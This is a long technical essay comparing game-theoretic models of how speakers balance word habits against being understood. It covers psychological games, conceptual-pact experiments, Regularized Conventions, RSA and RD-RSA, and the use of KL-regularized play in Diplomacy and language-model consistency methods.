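Battigalli and Dufwenberg call the beliefs in a psychological game endogenous, meaning that the analysis of the game determines them. For example, the analyst has to solve for the tip a taxi driver expects together with the tip he gets. But a speaker's habits are known before the game begins. Training produces them, and they stay at 0.70 and 0.60 whatever the two players do. Kang and colleagues allow habits to change slowly over time, but within any one game they are constant. The payoffs for the two cups therefore fit into a table of 16 cells, one for each pair of codebooks, and such a table defines an ordinary game.

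An example from Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory of reciprocity helps to check this. A woman and a man can each go to the opera or to a boxing match, and both get more out of the evening if they meet. In one equilibrium both go to the boxing, and she strictly prefers it to the opera. In another he still goes to the boxing, but she strictly prefers the opera, because each thinks the other is being unkind and wants to be unkind in return. Rabin pointed out that her preference could not reverse like this, with his action unchanged, if payoffs depended only on what people do. Such a reversal is also impossible with Kang and colleagues' payoffs. If the listener hands over the white cup (A) on "white" and the cream cup (B) on "pale", the speaker gets 0.28 from ordinary English and 0 from every other codebook, whatever anyone believes.

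Kang and colleagues also write of "action costs". When they adapt RSA and IBR to their setting, they define the cost of a message as 1 divided by its habitual probability. For the cream cup, the cost of "pale" is 1/0.40 = 2.5 and the cost of "white" is 1/0.60, or about 1.7. The formula could instead use a measure of how long or awkward a word is.

There is still a case for treating habits as beliefs. Kang and colleagues write that players are "expected to conform to evolved language habits", and a speaker's habits are a natural guide to what a listener expects of her. A listener who knew those habits, but hadn't yet thought about the two cups, would think there was a 60% chance of her calling the cream one "white". The theory can accommodate such early beliefs, since in the framework that Battigalli and colleagues published in 2019, payoffs can depend on what people believed at the start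 as well as at the end, and the analyst may take some restrictions on beliefs as given.

Once the players have settled on ordinary English, a listener who reasons about the game is certain that the speaker will say "pale" for the cream cup. But her payoff still contains the factor 0.40, as though he gave that word only a 40% chance. Perhaps she cares about what he expected before he thought about the situation. That motive is coherent, but nothing in the analysis can change his earlier expectation, so it works exactly like a fixed penalty for using the word. The 2020 model is therefore an ordinary game with habits in its payoffs, even if psychological game theory inspired it.

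### A cost for surprising the listener

For the motive to be belief-dependent in the strict sense, the payoff has to contain an expectation that the analysis can change. The following version is an invented illustration and not part of Kang and colleagues' model. The speaker's payoff is

(1 if she gets the right cup, 0 if not) − θ × (1 − α)

Here α is the probability the listener assigned beforehand to the speaker using that word for that cup, and θ measures how much she dislikes surprising him. The listener gets 1 for handing over the right cup and 0 otherwise.

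In a psychological equilibrium, his expectations match what she does. If they use ordinary English, he is certain she will say "white" for A and "pale" for B, so α is 1, nothing is deducted from her payoff, and she gets 1. If they use reversed English, he is certain of the reverse, and she gets 1 again. In either case she can't gain by switching words, because she would get the wrong cup and also surprise him. Fixed habits gave her a reason to prefer ordinary English, but expectations alone don't, because either code is fully expected once people use it.

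They can also stop her from using a helpful word. Suppose the listener would hand over A if she said "white" and B if she said "pale". She wants the cream cup, B, and θ is 2.

| What he expected her to say for the cream cup | Her payoff from "white" | Her payoff from "pale" |
|---|---|---|
| "pale", for certain | −2 | 1 |
| "white", with probability 60% | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| "white", with probability 75% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
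| "white", for certain | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, she could get the cup she wants by saying "pale", but she would feel so bad about surprising him that she says "white" and doesn't get it. If she does this every time, his certainty is justified. He then can't learn from "white" which cup she wants, so A is as good a guess as any, and she gets the right cup half the time. "Pale" is worth 1 − θ to her in that row, so this equilibrium exists whenever θ is at least 1. She avoids "pale" even though he would understand it, whereas in ordinary babbling a new word is useless because the listener would ignore it.

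The invented payoff passes Rabin's test because the speaker strictly prefers "pale" in the first row and "white" in the last, even though the listener interprets the words the same way in every row.

If q is the probability he gives to "white" for the cream cup, she has no reason to leave "white" when

θ × (2q − 1) ≥ 1

Battigalli and colleagues derive a similar condition for guilt. Bob can take 4 dollars or share them equally with Ann, and he is willing to share if θβ is at least 1, where β is the probability he thinks she gives to his sharing. Both conditions multiply how strongly someone feels (θ) by how strongly the other person expects something. To keep the speaker from saying "pale", θ would have to be at least 5 when q is 60%, as in the original habits, but only 1 when q is 100%.

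When θ is 2, the threshold is 75%. A listener who starts 60% sure of "white" will hear "pale", and if he learns from this, he will come to expect "pale". A listener who starts 80% sure will hear "white" and become more sure of it. The same dislike of surprising people can therefore support a useful distinction in one community and suppress it in another.

### Mixing old habits with present expectations

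Most listeners probably expect a bit of both, what people usually say and what a sensible speaker would say here. To represent this, replace α in the invented payoff with

w × h + (1 − w) × α

The fixed number h is the speaker's habitual probability of using the word for that cup, and w is the weight on habit, from 0 to 1. Under ordinary English, α is 1, so the remaining surprise is w × 0.30 for the white cup and w × 0.60 for the cream cup, or 0.45w on average. Under reversed English, it is w × 0.70 and w × 0.40, or 0.55w on average. The payoffs below are for θ = 1.

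| Weight on habit (w) | Speaker's payoff, ordinary English | Speaker's payoff, reversed English | Smallest θ that can keep her saying "white" for both cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.00 |

Any weight on habit breaks the tie. The listener gets 1 from either code, so ordinary English becomes the Pareto-dominant equilibrium and GameTable's rule would select it. Habit also makes it harder for "white" to replace "pale", because "white" never becomes the only word the listener expects for the cream cup. But a speaker with a θ of 2 could still get stuck with "white" at a weight of 0.5. If the weight is 1, expectations are fixed and the game is an ordinary one again.

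Economists already use similar mixtures. In Bernheim's model of conformity, onlookers combine a fixed view of how tastes are spread through the population with what they expect people of each taste to wear. Battigalli and Dufwenberg count the resulting estimate as endogenous because it depends on how people choose. By that standard, the cup game with mixed expectations is a psychological game as long as w is below 1 and θ is above 0.

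### Is the usual word simply easier?

Experiments are needed to show whether real speakers dislike surprising people in this way. Some apparent loyalty to habit certainly needs no such motive. In *Good-Enough Production*, Koranda, Zettersten and MacDonald (2022) taught 181 adults, all students, eight invented words such as "pim" and "blit" for eight compass directions, 45 degrees apart. Four of the words came up four times as often in training as the other four. The students then played a game in which they typed a word to send elves towards buried treasure, which often lay between two directions they had learned.

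The game gave more points for the closer word. If the treasure lay 20 degrees from the direction of a rare word and 25 degrees from that of a common one, the rare word was worth about 25 points and the common one about 20. Answering 300 milliseconds faster changed the score by only about 4%, or roughly one point in this case. People still used the common words for some directions that were closer to a rare one. Across the four experiments, the estimated shift in the boundary between the two kinds of word was 3.1, 7.2, 6.0 and 3.8 degrees.

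Forgetting doesn't seem to explain most of this. In the first three experiments, the effect remained when Koranda and colleagues counted only the students who could still name all eight directions at the end. In the fourth, the effect was no longer statistically significant among the 33 students who could do this. The fourth experiment was also the strictest, because students got extra practice at recognising the directions with rare names, so that only the words differed in familiarity.

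Elves have no expectations about which word a student will type, so we don't need anything like α to explain the results. The results also fit poorly with Kang and colleagues' payoff, because a player in that model never risks a misunderstanding to use a more habitual word, while these students regularly gave up some accuracy to do so. The comparison isn't exact, since an elf sent a few degrees off course may still find something, while a listener who hands over the wrong cup has failed completely.

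Familiar words show the same pattern. According to *Accessibility factors that lead to good-enough language production* (2022), people use more specific names for things when those names are common, when they have just been reminded of them, and when there is no time pressure. If the effort lies in retrieving the word, a tighter deadline should make speakers use common words more often, and a larger reward for precision should counter this. *When precision pays* describes experiments with the compass task that vary both the deadline and the reward.

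### Does it matter who is listening?

Effort can explain why a speaker prefers a common word in general, but it explains less well why the speaker's choice of word differs between partners. In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark found that a speaker who had called a car "the sportscar", to tell it apart from a station wagon, tended to keep calling it that when it was the only car there and "the car" would have been enough. They proposed that the speaker and partner had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement about how to think of the object. Recent practice with the word could also explain why the speaker kept using it, but a pact should apply only between the people who made it.

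Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested this with 24 listeners. Each listener worked with a speaker from the laboratory until they had settled on a description of an unusual object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a new one referred to the object again, using the old description or a different one, such as "the silver pipe". The two speakers took turns leaving the room, so the listener had no reason to think the new speaker knew the old description.

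When the speaker kept to "the shiny cylinder", listeners found the object equally fast whoever was speaking. When the speaker said "the silver pipe" instead, listeners took about 286 milliseconds longer if the original speaker was the one talking, but the new speaker's use of the phrase caused no such interference. Ease of speaking can't account for this, because the delay is in the listener, who hears the same words for the same object in both cases.

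Psychologists have argued ever since about how much of this has to do with beliefs. In an earlier experiment by Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar, an established description helped listeners find the object about 1.5 seconds sooner, and it hardly mattered who had established it. *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension* (Kronmüller and Barr, 2015) reviews this work, including the pair's two 2007 experiments with recorded voices. In those experiments, a changed description put listeners at a disadvantage within 300 to 600 milliseconds, whoever was speaking. Listeners allowed for a new speaker only after about 1.5 seconds in one experiment and 0.9 seconds in the other. When they also had to remember a string of digits, it took more than 2.4 seconds. This suggests that listeners first react to a mismatch with what they remember, and only then make the effort to consider who is talking.

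Brennan and Joy Hanna replied that nobody can make an agreement with a recording. They went back to the 2003 data, which came from live conversations, and found that who was speaking made a difference after 600 to 900 milliseconds. Even in those data, the general effect of a changed description came first.

Kronmüller and Barr then pooled ten experiments. They found that listeners do cope better when a change of wording comes from a new speaker, an effect that becomes reliable about 0.8 seconds after the description begins. They also found a small advantage when the original speaker repeats an old description, which is over by 0.7 seconds and which half of the individual experiments had missed. To compare the partner's role with that of plain memory, they used the index

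2X / (X + Y) − 1

X is the benefit of keeping the old description rather than changing it when the original speaker is talking, and Y is the same benefit when a different speaker is talking. The index is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if only the original speaker matters. It averaged 0.55, which corresponds to a benefit about 3.4 times as large for the original speaker. This average is rough, because the calculation keeps the index between 0 and 1, so random variation tends to pull it towards the middle. Still, it suggests that an account based only on partners, or only on general memory, would miss much of the effect.

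The partner's influence could be a form of memory. A voice may remind the listener of the words that went with it, without his thinking about what the speaker knows or has agreed to. William Horton and Daniel Slaten found in 2012 that listeners looked at an object sooner when they heard the voice that had described it earlier, even though they had only heard recordings. Hadas Shintel and Keysar had tested the role of beliefs more directly in 2007. Some listeners watched alone a video of the speaker describing the objects, so she couldn't know that they had seen it. Others watched it with her. When she later changed her descriptions, both groups slowed by about the same amount. If the delay came from a broken agreement, it should have been longer for those who had watched with her. These listeners seem to have just predicted that she would talk as she had before. Barr and colleagues (2025),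 in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, still call the influence of shared knowledge on moment-by-moment understanding controversial.

A prediction of that sort is enough to give α a value, but it doesn't show that speakers care about α. All these experiments time listeners, and a speaker might avoid an unexpected word because she dislikes surprising people or because she wants her cup quickly. If only the delay matters to her, an analyst could count it as part of the conversation's ordinary outcome, just as Rayco's opinion of Sally could stand for her wage.

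An experimenter could separate these motives by making sure that either word works. A computer that accepts both "white" and "pale" could hand over the cup after a fixed delay, while a person listens. Beforehand, the speaker would practise one of the words on her own and read the listener's private prediction of which word she will use. If she cares only about ease, she should use the word she practised, whatever he predicted. If she cares only about not surprising him, she should use the word he thinks more likely, however small θ is. She may well do something in between, and varying the amount of practice would then show how much ease she gives up to meet his expectation.

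### Conventions and norms

Expectations were central to the theory of convention well before anyone put them into payoffs. For David Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. Speakers use this expectation to choose a word that will be understood, but the expectation doesn't itself change their payoffs. Lewis therefore needs only ordinary payoffs, and a speaker who knew that the listener would understand "pale" would have no reason to avoid it. Lewis did add that people who break a convention tend to meet with disapproval.

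The economist Robert Sugden gave that disapproval a larger role. He argued that people come to resent those who break a convention they were counting on, and that most of us want to avoid being resented. Other people's expectations then become a motive in themselves, as in a psychological game. But people feel this resentment because they have been harmed. A listener who immediately understands an unexpected "pale" has not been harmed, so Sugden's motive is closer to the taxi passenger's guilt than to the invented penalty for surprise.

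The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are about what others believe one ought to do. Empirical expectations are enough to sustain a convention, but people follow a social norm only if they also have normative expectations. The α in the cup game is a purely empirical expectation. A man may be certain that his friend will call the cream cup "white" without thinking that she should. If she keeps to habit because of a norm, she must believe that he would think it wrong to say "pale", and measuring how often people use the word cannot show that she believes this.

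Young children seem to think some words are wrong. Kronmüller and Barr describe a 2010 study by Danielle Matthews, Elena Lieven and Michael Tomasello, in which children aged three to five followed two adults' instructions to move objects. When an adult changed the name of an object, the children often protested, although earlier checks had shown that both names suited it equally well. They were most confused when the adult who had introduced the old name dropped it, as we would expect if the name were a pact between them. But they also protested when the other adult, who had never agreed to the old name, used the new one.

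## What other models balance habit against being understood?

A speaker who keeps to her habits may be harder to understand. She can never trade understanding for habit under Kang and colleagues' payoffs, but she can in Jacob and colleagues' Regularized Conventions (ReCo) model. In ReCo, the speaker and listener each receive a payoff equal to the probability that the listener picks the right object, minus a penalty for moving away from a default way of using words. The default can be literal meaning or, as in the cups example, habit. An equilibrium of a game with such penalties is called a regularised equilibrium.

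### The price of leaving a habit

The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let S₀(m | c) be the speaker's default probability of using the word m for the cup c, and S(m | c) the probability she adopts instead. Her divergence for that cup is the sum over her words of

S(m | c) × ln[S(m | c) / S₀(m | c)]

By default, she says "white" for the cream cup (B) 60% of the time and "pale" 40% of the time. If she raises "pale" to 68%, the divergence is

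0.68 × ln(0.68/0.40) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.60) = 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16

| How often she says "pale" for the cream cup | Divergence from habit |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 68% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.92 |

Moving the first ten points away from habit adds 0.02 to the penalty, while moving the last ten adds 0.37. A small change of habit is therefore worthwhile for almost any gain in understanding, but complete consistency carries a large penalty.

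The speaker's penalty for dropping a word altogether is finite, but her penalty for using a word that she never uses by default is infinite. If she never calls the white cup "ivory" by default, she won't start, however large the benefit, even if the listener would understand her perfectly.

With no difference in effort between words, the payoffs are

speaker: P(right cup) − λ × (the sum of her divergences for the cups)

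listener: P(right cup) − λ × (the sum of his divergences for the words)

The weight λ sets how much each player cares about habit, and it can differ between players. For two equally likely cups and two words, the rescaled weight λ̂ = 2λ, which multiplies the average divergence instead of the sum, is easier to use.

### Running the model on the cups

Jacob and colleagues look for an equilibrium by computing in rounds. In each update the speaker gives a word a probability proportional to

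exp{[L̄(c | m) + λ̂ ln S₀(m | c)] / [1/(ηn) + λ̂]}

Here n counts the rounds so far, L̄(c | m) is the listener's average probability, over those rounds, of picking c on hearing m, and η controls how quickly the players respond. The listener updates in the same way, using his own defaults and the speaker's average. As n grows, 1/(ηn) shrinks to nothing. Once the averages settle, the speaker's rule is

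S(m | c) ∝ S₀(m | c) × exp[L(c | m) / λ̂]

She multiplies the habitual probability of each word by a bonus for being understood, and the bonus is larger when λ̂ is small.

With the original habits and a λ̂ of 0.5, the players settle into a pattern where she says "white" for the white cup (A) 88% of the time and "pale" for the cream cup 68% of the time. He hands over the white cup 79% of the time when he hears "white", and the cream cup equally often when he hears "pale". Under the rule, "white" scores 0.60 × exp(0.21/0.5) = 0.91 for the cream cup and "pale" scores 0.40 × exp(0.79/0.5) = 1.94, so she says "pale" 1.94/2.85, or 68%, of the time.

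Other weights give these results:

| λ̂ | "White" for A | "Pale" for B | He hands over the matching cup | She gets the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 68% | 79% | 66% |
| 1 | 74% | 45% | 60% | 52% |
| extremely large | 70% | 40% | 55% | 51% |

Most of the change happens as the weight goes from 0.25 to 1. As she becomes more consistent, he has more reason to rely on her words, which gives her more reason to be consistent. A moderate change in the weight therefore has a large effect.

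The speaker's alternatives show why she stops at 68% when λ̂ is 0.5. Suppose the listener continues to hand over the matching cup 79% of the time:

| What she does | Right cup | Average divergence | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to her habits | 53% | 0 | 0.53 |
| Says "white" for A 88% of the time and "pale" for B 68% | 66% | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Always says "white" for A and "pale" for B | 79% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

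If each word had a fixed payoff, she could always do at least as well by using one word for each cup. Here she does strictly better by mixing words, because the penalty depends on how often she plans to use each one. ReCo would fit the framework of dynamic psychological games, which allows payoffs to depend on a player's own plans. But her payoff doesn't depend on what the listener believes about her, and her defaults are as fixed as the habits in the 2020 model.

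### Graded and all-or-nothing payoffs

With the same habits, GameTable gives the speaker the right cup every time, compared with 66% of the time for ReCo at λ̂ = 0.5. The ReCo figure assumes that both players choose at random with the probabilities they have settled on. If each always chose the more likely option, the speaker would always get the right cup. GameTable is better here for someone designing machines to communicate, but a psychologist may prefer ReCo because people vary their words and sometimes misunderstand each other.

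The models differ most when habits hardly distinguish the cups. For example, the speaker might habitually say "white" 61% of the time for the white cup and 60% of the time for the cream one, while the listener habitually hands over the matching cup 50.5% of the time on hearing either word. GameTable still yields a perfect code from these habits, whereas with ReCo and a λ̂ of 0.5, the listener gets the right cup 53% of the time. ReCo's result seems more realistic for two words that people use almost interchangeably.

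ReCo does not resolve a conflict between the players' habits, though. In the earlier example, she leaned towards ordinary English and he leaned towards the reverse. With λ̂ = 0.5, the two habits almost exactly cancel, so he treats both words as uninformative and she gets the right cup half the time; GameTable did no better in this example.

Because ReCo counts expected success, it avoids two other weaknesses of the 2020 payoff. It gives credit for partial success, so if there are three cups and only two words, a code that works for two of the cups earns credit for those two. It also takes into account how likely each cup is. The speaker's payoff can include the effort of using a word as well.

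Jacob and colleagues use likelihood and effort to explain why "I got the car to start" suggests some difficulty, while "I started the car" doesn't. In their example, a normal event has a probability of two thirds and an unusual one a probability of one third. A short phrase takes the speaker 0.1 units of effort and a long one 0.2. By default, both phrases are equally likely for both events, so habit doesn't link either phrase to a particular event. The effort saved by the short phrase counts for twice as much with the normal event, because that event is twice as likely. The speaker therefore shifts more towards the short phrase for the normal event than for the unusual one. The listener responds to this difference, and the short phrase comes to mean the normal event and the long phrase the unusual one. Standard RSA needs substantial changes to predict this.

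ReCo also takes much less computation than the 2020 table. With ten messages and five candidates, each round updates 50 probabilities per player, so 2,000 rounds for two players take about 200,000 probability updates. The table has about 10¹² cells. Jacob and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds in milliseconds. ReCo still needs a finite list of messages and meanings, which an open-ended conversation doesn't provide.

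### What the guarantees cover

A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. Jacob and colleagues state that the update rule guarantees that total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The record of both players' choices therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria of the game with penalties.

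A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint plan, perhaps based on a shared coin toss, that no player would want to abandon in advance for one fixed strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is such a plan, but not every such plan is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a speaker and listener toss a coin before each request and use ordinary English on heads and reversed English on tails. They always succeed, so if we ignore habit, neither wants to opt out. On average, each player uses each code half the time. But if they chose their codes with separate coin tosses, they would succeed only half the time. A guarantee about the record of play therefore doesn't ensure that the players' average habits form a useful code, or even an equilibrium.

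A stronger result holds for games like this one, in which the players share the same measure of success. Any change that benefits one player therefore also raises a single quantity, which is success minus both penalties and any effort. In such a game, similar updates converge to a regularised Nash equilibrium if the penalty is modified slightly to make it smoother. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) point this out for a related method in *The Consensus Game*, but they left the penalty unmodified because the updates already converged well in practice.

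Even then, there may be several equilibria. In the cups example, reversed English also becomes a regularised equilibrium when λ̂ falls below about 0.37. At 0.25, the players could settle on "pale" for the white cup 95% of the time and "white" for the cream cup 98% of the time, and she would get the right cup 94% of the time. Updates that start from even probabilities lead to ordinary English, because habit tips the first updates that way and the players then reinforce each other. In one set of tests, Jacob and colleagues ran the updates with ten random seeds and kept the run with the highest sum of the two payoffs. This rule also favours ordinary English for the cups.

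Another guarantee limits a player's divergence from the default to roughly 1/λ. For the cups with λ̂ = 0.25, λ is 0.125 and the limit is 8. The speaker's divergences under a perfectly consistent reversed code add up to 1.7, so the limit doesn't rule out that code. The guarantee is informative only when habit has much more weight.

### What RSA's rounds maximise

ReCo starts from a payoff and then looks for an equilibrium. RSA starts from a procedure, and for years researchers assumed that further rounds of it would make communication more successful. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that this is not always so. If words take no effort, the rounds of standard RSA increase

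H + α × E[ln L(c | m)]

The second part measures success and is highest, at zero, when the listener is always certain of the right meaning. H is the entropy of the speaker's choice of word for a given meaning, or how unpredictable that choice is. It is zero if she always uses the same word for a cup, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if she chooses between two words with equal probability. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret precision as effort, so in their view a speaker who chooses words more randomly is making less effort.

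For two equally likely cups, a perfect code scores 0 whatever α is. Random talk scores 0.69 − 0.69α, because the listener can only guess, so it is better than the perfect code when α is below 1 and worse when α is above 1. The same threshold holds for any number of equally likely meanings, as long as there are as many words as meanings and each word is at least slightly possible for each meaning.

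Suppose the listener starts by handing over the matching cup 90% of the time, whichever word he hears. His odds of being right are then 9 to 1, and each round of standard RSA raises them to the power α. With α = 2, they become 81 to 1 after one round. With α = 1, they never change. With α = 0.5, they fall to 3 to 1 after one round and 1.7 to 1 after two, so his accuracy drops from 90% to 75% and then 63%. The listener's step never reduces success, but the speaker's can, because she also values variety.

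Kang and colleagues' version of RSA penalises less habitual messages and sets α to 1. By the same mathematics, their speaker maximises the average of ln L(c | m) minus her Kullback-Leibler divergence from habit. She therefore still calls the cream cup "white" 20% of the time, however many rounds there are. Averaged over the two cups, that outcome scores −0.62 on this measure, slightly better than the −0.64 for the perfectly consistent ordinary code.

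RSA and ReCo are therefore similar, and Jacob and colleagues describe ReCo as a possible variant of RSA. ReCo averages over earlier rounds and applies both players' defaults in every round, whereas Kang and colleagues' listener uses his default only at the start. RSA also scores a word by the logarithm of the listener's chance of understanding it, while ReCo uses the chance itself. If that chance falls from 10% to 1%, the word's score falls by 2.3 in RSA when α is 1, but by only 0.09 in ReCo. RSA speakers therefore have a much stronger incentive to avoid words that the listener is very unlikely to understand.

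Zaslavsky and colleagues also propose a modified model, RD-RSA, based on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about how to compress messages without losing too much of what matters. The model penalizes its speaker for the amount of information her words carry about her meaning. This amount equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between her distribution of words for each meaning and her overall distribution of words. ReCo compares her words with a fixed default, while RD-RSA compares them with her own overall usage, which changes as she reasons.

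RSA and RD-RSA differ in how they treat a word that fits everything. Suppose the speaker has to pick out one of three faces and could call any of them "my friend". If α is 0.5, an RSA speaker uses all her words almost equally often, which tells the listener little, while an RD-RSA speaker says "my friend" every time. If α is 3, the RSA speaker occasionally uses "my friend" for one of the faces, purely for variety. RD-RSA allows this but rates using one word per face equally well.

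It isn't yet clear from people's choices which account is better. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared both models with answers from an online game about three faces, one with only a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat. A listener who hears "glasses" should choose the face with glasses and a moustache, since a speaker who meant the one with the hat could have been clearer by saying "hat". At its best settings, RSA had a correlation of 0.98 with people's answers, after one round, and RD-RSA had 0.97, after five. In both models, except for RD-RSA at α = 1, the fit improved for a few rounds and then got worse.

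### Against human judgments

Jacob and colleagues tested ReCo on four reference games for which Michael Frank had collected people's estimates of what a word was likely to mean. One of them, "complex", has the same pattern of faces. The table gives the correlation between each model's probabilities and people's average estimates:

| Game | ReCo | RSA | RD-RSA | Best reply to a literal speaker | Literal listener |
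|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 95.96% | 95.07% | 94.98% | 90.04% | 73.57% |
| Complex | 98.18% | 94.74% | 94.35% | 97.83% | 83.86% |
| Simple | 96.02% | 96.02% | 96.02% | 88.16% | 70.10% |
| Odd man out | 94.97% | 94.97% | 94.97% | 94.97% | 94.97% |
| Twins | 97.61% | 97.61% | 98.98% | 93.43% | 97.61% |

ReCo beats RSA by less than one percentage point over all four games. The published text also describes modest improvements on three of the four games, but in these figures ReCo beats RSA only on the complex game and ties with it on the other three. RD-RSA does better than both on the "twins" game.

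The figures come from each model's best settings for these judgments. ReCo has two adjustable weights, one for each player, and RSA has α and the number of rounds. The figures therefore show how closely each model can fit known answers, not how well it predicts new ones, though ReCo's fit held up over a wide range of speaker weights. ReCo's advantage on the complex game is partly specific to this data, since RSA had already reached 0.98 with Zaslavsky and colleagues' data for the same pattern of faces.

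A worked case from the complex game suggests that the equilibrium itself contributes little. When Jacob and colleagues set λ to 1 for the speaker and 0.1 for the listener, the speaker barely moves from her default, saying "glasses" for the face with glasses and a moustache 53% of the time instead of 50%. The listener adapts much more, giving the face with only a moustache a probability of 84% when he hears "moustache". The result is close to a single reply to a literal speaker, and the simple best reply already achieves a correlation of 97.83% on this game.

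In the other test, people described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. A purplish colour might be "blue" beside one set of alternatives and "purple" beside another. The data came from 948 games with 46,994 descriptions. Jacob and colleagues trained neural networks to supply the default speaker and listener, then measured how often each model picked the colour the person meant. On the test set, ReCo was right 83.62% of the time and RSA 83.41%. The test set held a tenth of the descriptions, so the difference is about ten descriptions out of 4,700. The default listener alone scored 83.34%. Its input already included all three colours, so it had probably learned much of the effect of context before any ReCo or RSA reasoning was applied.

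ReCo therefore performs about as well as RSA on these tests, or at most slightly better. The stronger argument for ReCo is theoretical. It derives both players' behaviour from a stated payoff, and adding rounds only improves the approximation to an equilibrium, whereas an RSA modeller has to choose how many rounds to use.

### From Diplomacy to language models

The method began with board games. A program that learns by playing against copies of itself can become very strong, but it may play in ways that people don't understand or can't coordinate with. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives each player its expected reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its strategy from a default, which is a model trained to imitate people. If the default instead makes all actions equally likely, the method approaches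 a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. A default learned from people also allows for actions that are popular for reasons other than their expected reward.

They tested it in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory and need allies. In this version, players could communicate only through their moves. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people better than programs with no penalty. A small penalty for departing from human habits helped it win, presumably because the other players had those habits too.

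*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that programs would almost certainly not end up speaking English if they learned to cooperate by talking only to copies of themselves. This is the problem of reversed English again, with vastly more possible codes. The paper's Diplomacy program assumed that other players varied in how closely they kept to human habits, while it used a low λ for its own moves. Two versions of the program played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores.

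The program Cicero added negotiation in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how Cicero combined a language model with planning, and calls it the first AI agent to reach human level in the game.

*The Consensus Game* applied the penalty to language models a month before the first version of ReCo appeared. A language model may give one answer to a question but judge a different answer correct when asked to check it. The method treats these two uses of the same model as players in a game. The generator is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a list, and the discriminator guesses which instruction the generator received. Both earn 1 if the guess is right. Without a penalty, they could agree to treat "Nairobi" as the correct birthplace of Barack Obama and "Honolulu" as an incorrect one. The penalty keeps each player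 close to the language model's original probabilities.

On a set of difficult school science questions, the method raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a small language model from 2023, from 47.3% to 58.3%. A version nine times its size scored 56.0%. Comparing how likely an answer was when the model was asked for a correct answer and when it was asked for an incorrect one accounted for most of the gain, raising accuracy to 56.5% without the game. On school mathematics, the method did about as well as taking a majority vote among 20 attempts.

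Some work on language from 2025 and 2026 keeps the default but doesn't search for an equilibrium. *On the Same Wavelength?* uses RSA to refine a language model's clues and guesses, but it doesn't keep refining them until neither the speaker nor the listener would change strategy.

Nath and colleagues extend a similar formula to several speakers. In their theory, the probability of a set of messages is proportional to the product of the speakers' default probabilities, multiplied by a score for how well the messages together inform the builder. This has the same form as ReCo's rule of default times bonus, but the builder's response comes from a given listener model, whereas in ReCo the listener also adapts to the speaker. They also cite a 2024 result that extends the idea to ordinary training on human feedback, where the original language model is the default speaker and a learned measure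 of people's preferences is the listener.

Researchers who train neural networks to invent a language have used statistics to derive a similar trade-off. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) describes Ueda and Taniguchi's version of the signalling game, in which the networks balance the information they convey against the surprisal of their messages. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a message's probability, and Ueda and Taniguchi treat it as a measure of the listener's mental effort. The game therefore penalizes an unusual message even when the listener understands it.

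## How do single conversations change the habits?

A speaker who asks for the "pale" cup and gets the cream one has a small reason to say "pale" again next time. Kang and colleagues treat habits as fixed or slowly changing, and in a footnote they leave the effect of repeated conversations on long-term habits to future work. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper noted that studies of real conversation describe how usages that people work out in particular exchanges later become habits.

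### One step on the cups

An invented rule illustrates how this could work. Whenever the speaker gets the right cup, her habit for that cup moves a tenth of the way towards the word she used:

new habit = old habit + 0.1 × (1 − old habit)

By habit, the speaker says "pale" for the cream cup 40% of the time. GameTable's reasoning leads her to say it anyway, and the listener understands. Her habit rises to 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.46 after one success and to 0.514 after a second, which makes "pale" her most common word for the cream cup. If both players now do what they do most often, she gets the right cup every time without either of them having to reason about these two cups.

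They still need to reason if they choose at random in proportion to their habits, because she would say "white" for the cream cup almost half the time. Suppose the listener's habits change by the same rule, and the players go on using ordinary English for both cups:

| Successes with each cup | She says "pale" for the cream cup | He hands over the matching cup | Right cup by habit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
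| 0 | 40% | 55% | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 64% | 54% |
| 10 | 79% | 84% | 74% |
| 20 | 93% | 95% | 90% |

Reasoning makes this learning much faster. Without it, she would often say "white" for the cream cup, sometimes get the cup by luck, and so strengthen her habit of using the less useful word. At the start, a request for the cream cup would raise her habit of saying "pale" by only 0.0024 on average, compared with 0.06 when both players reason.

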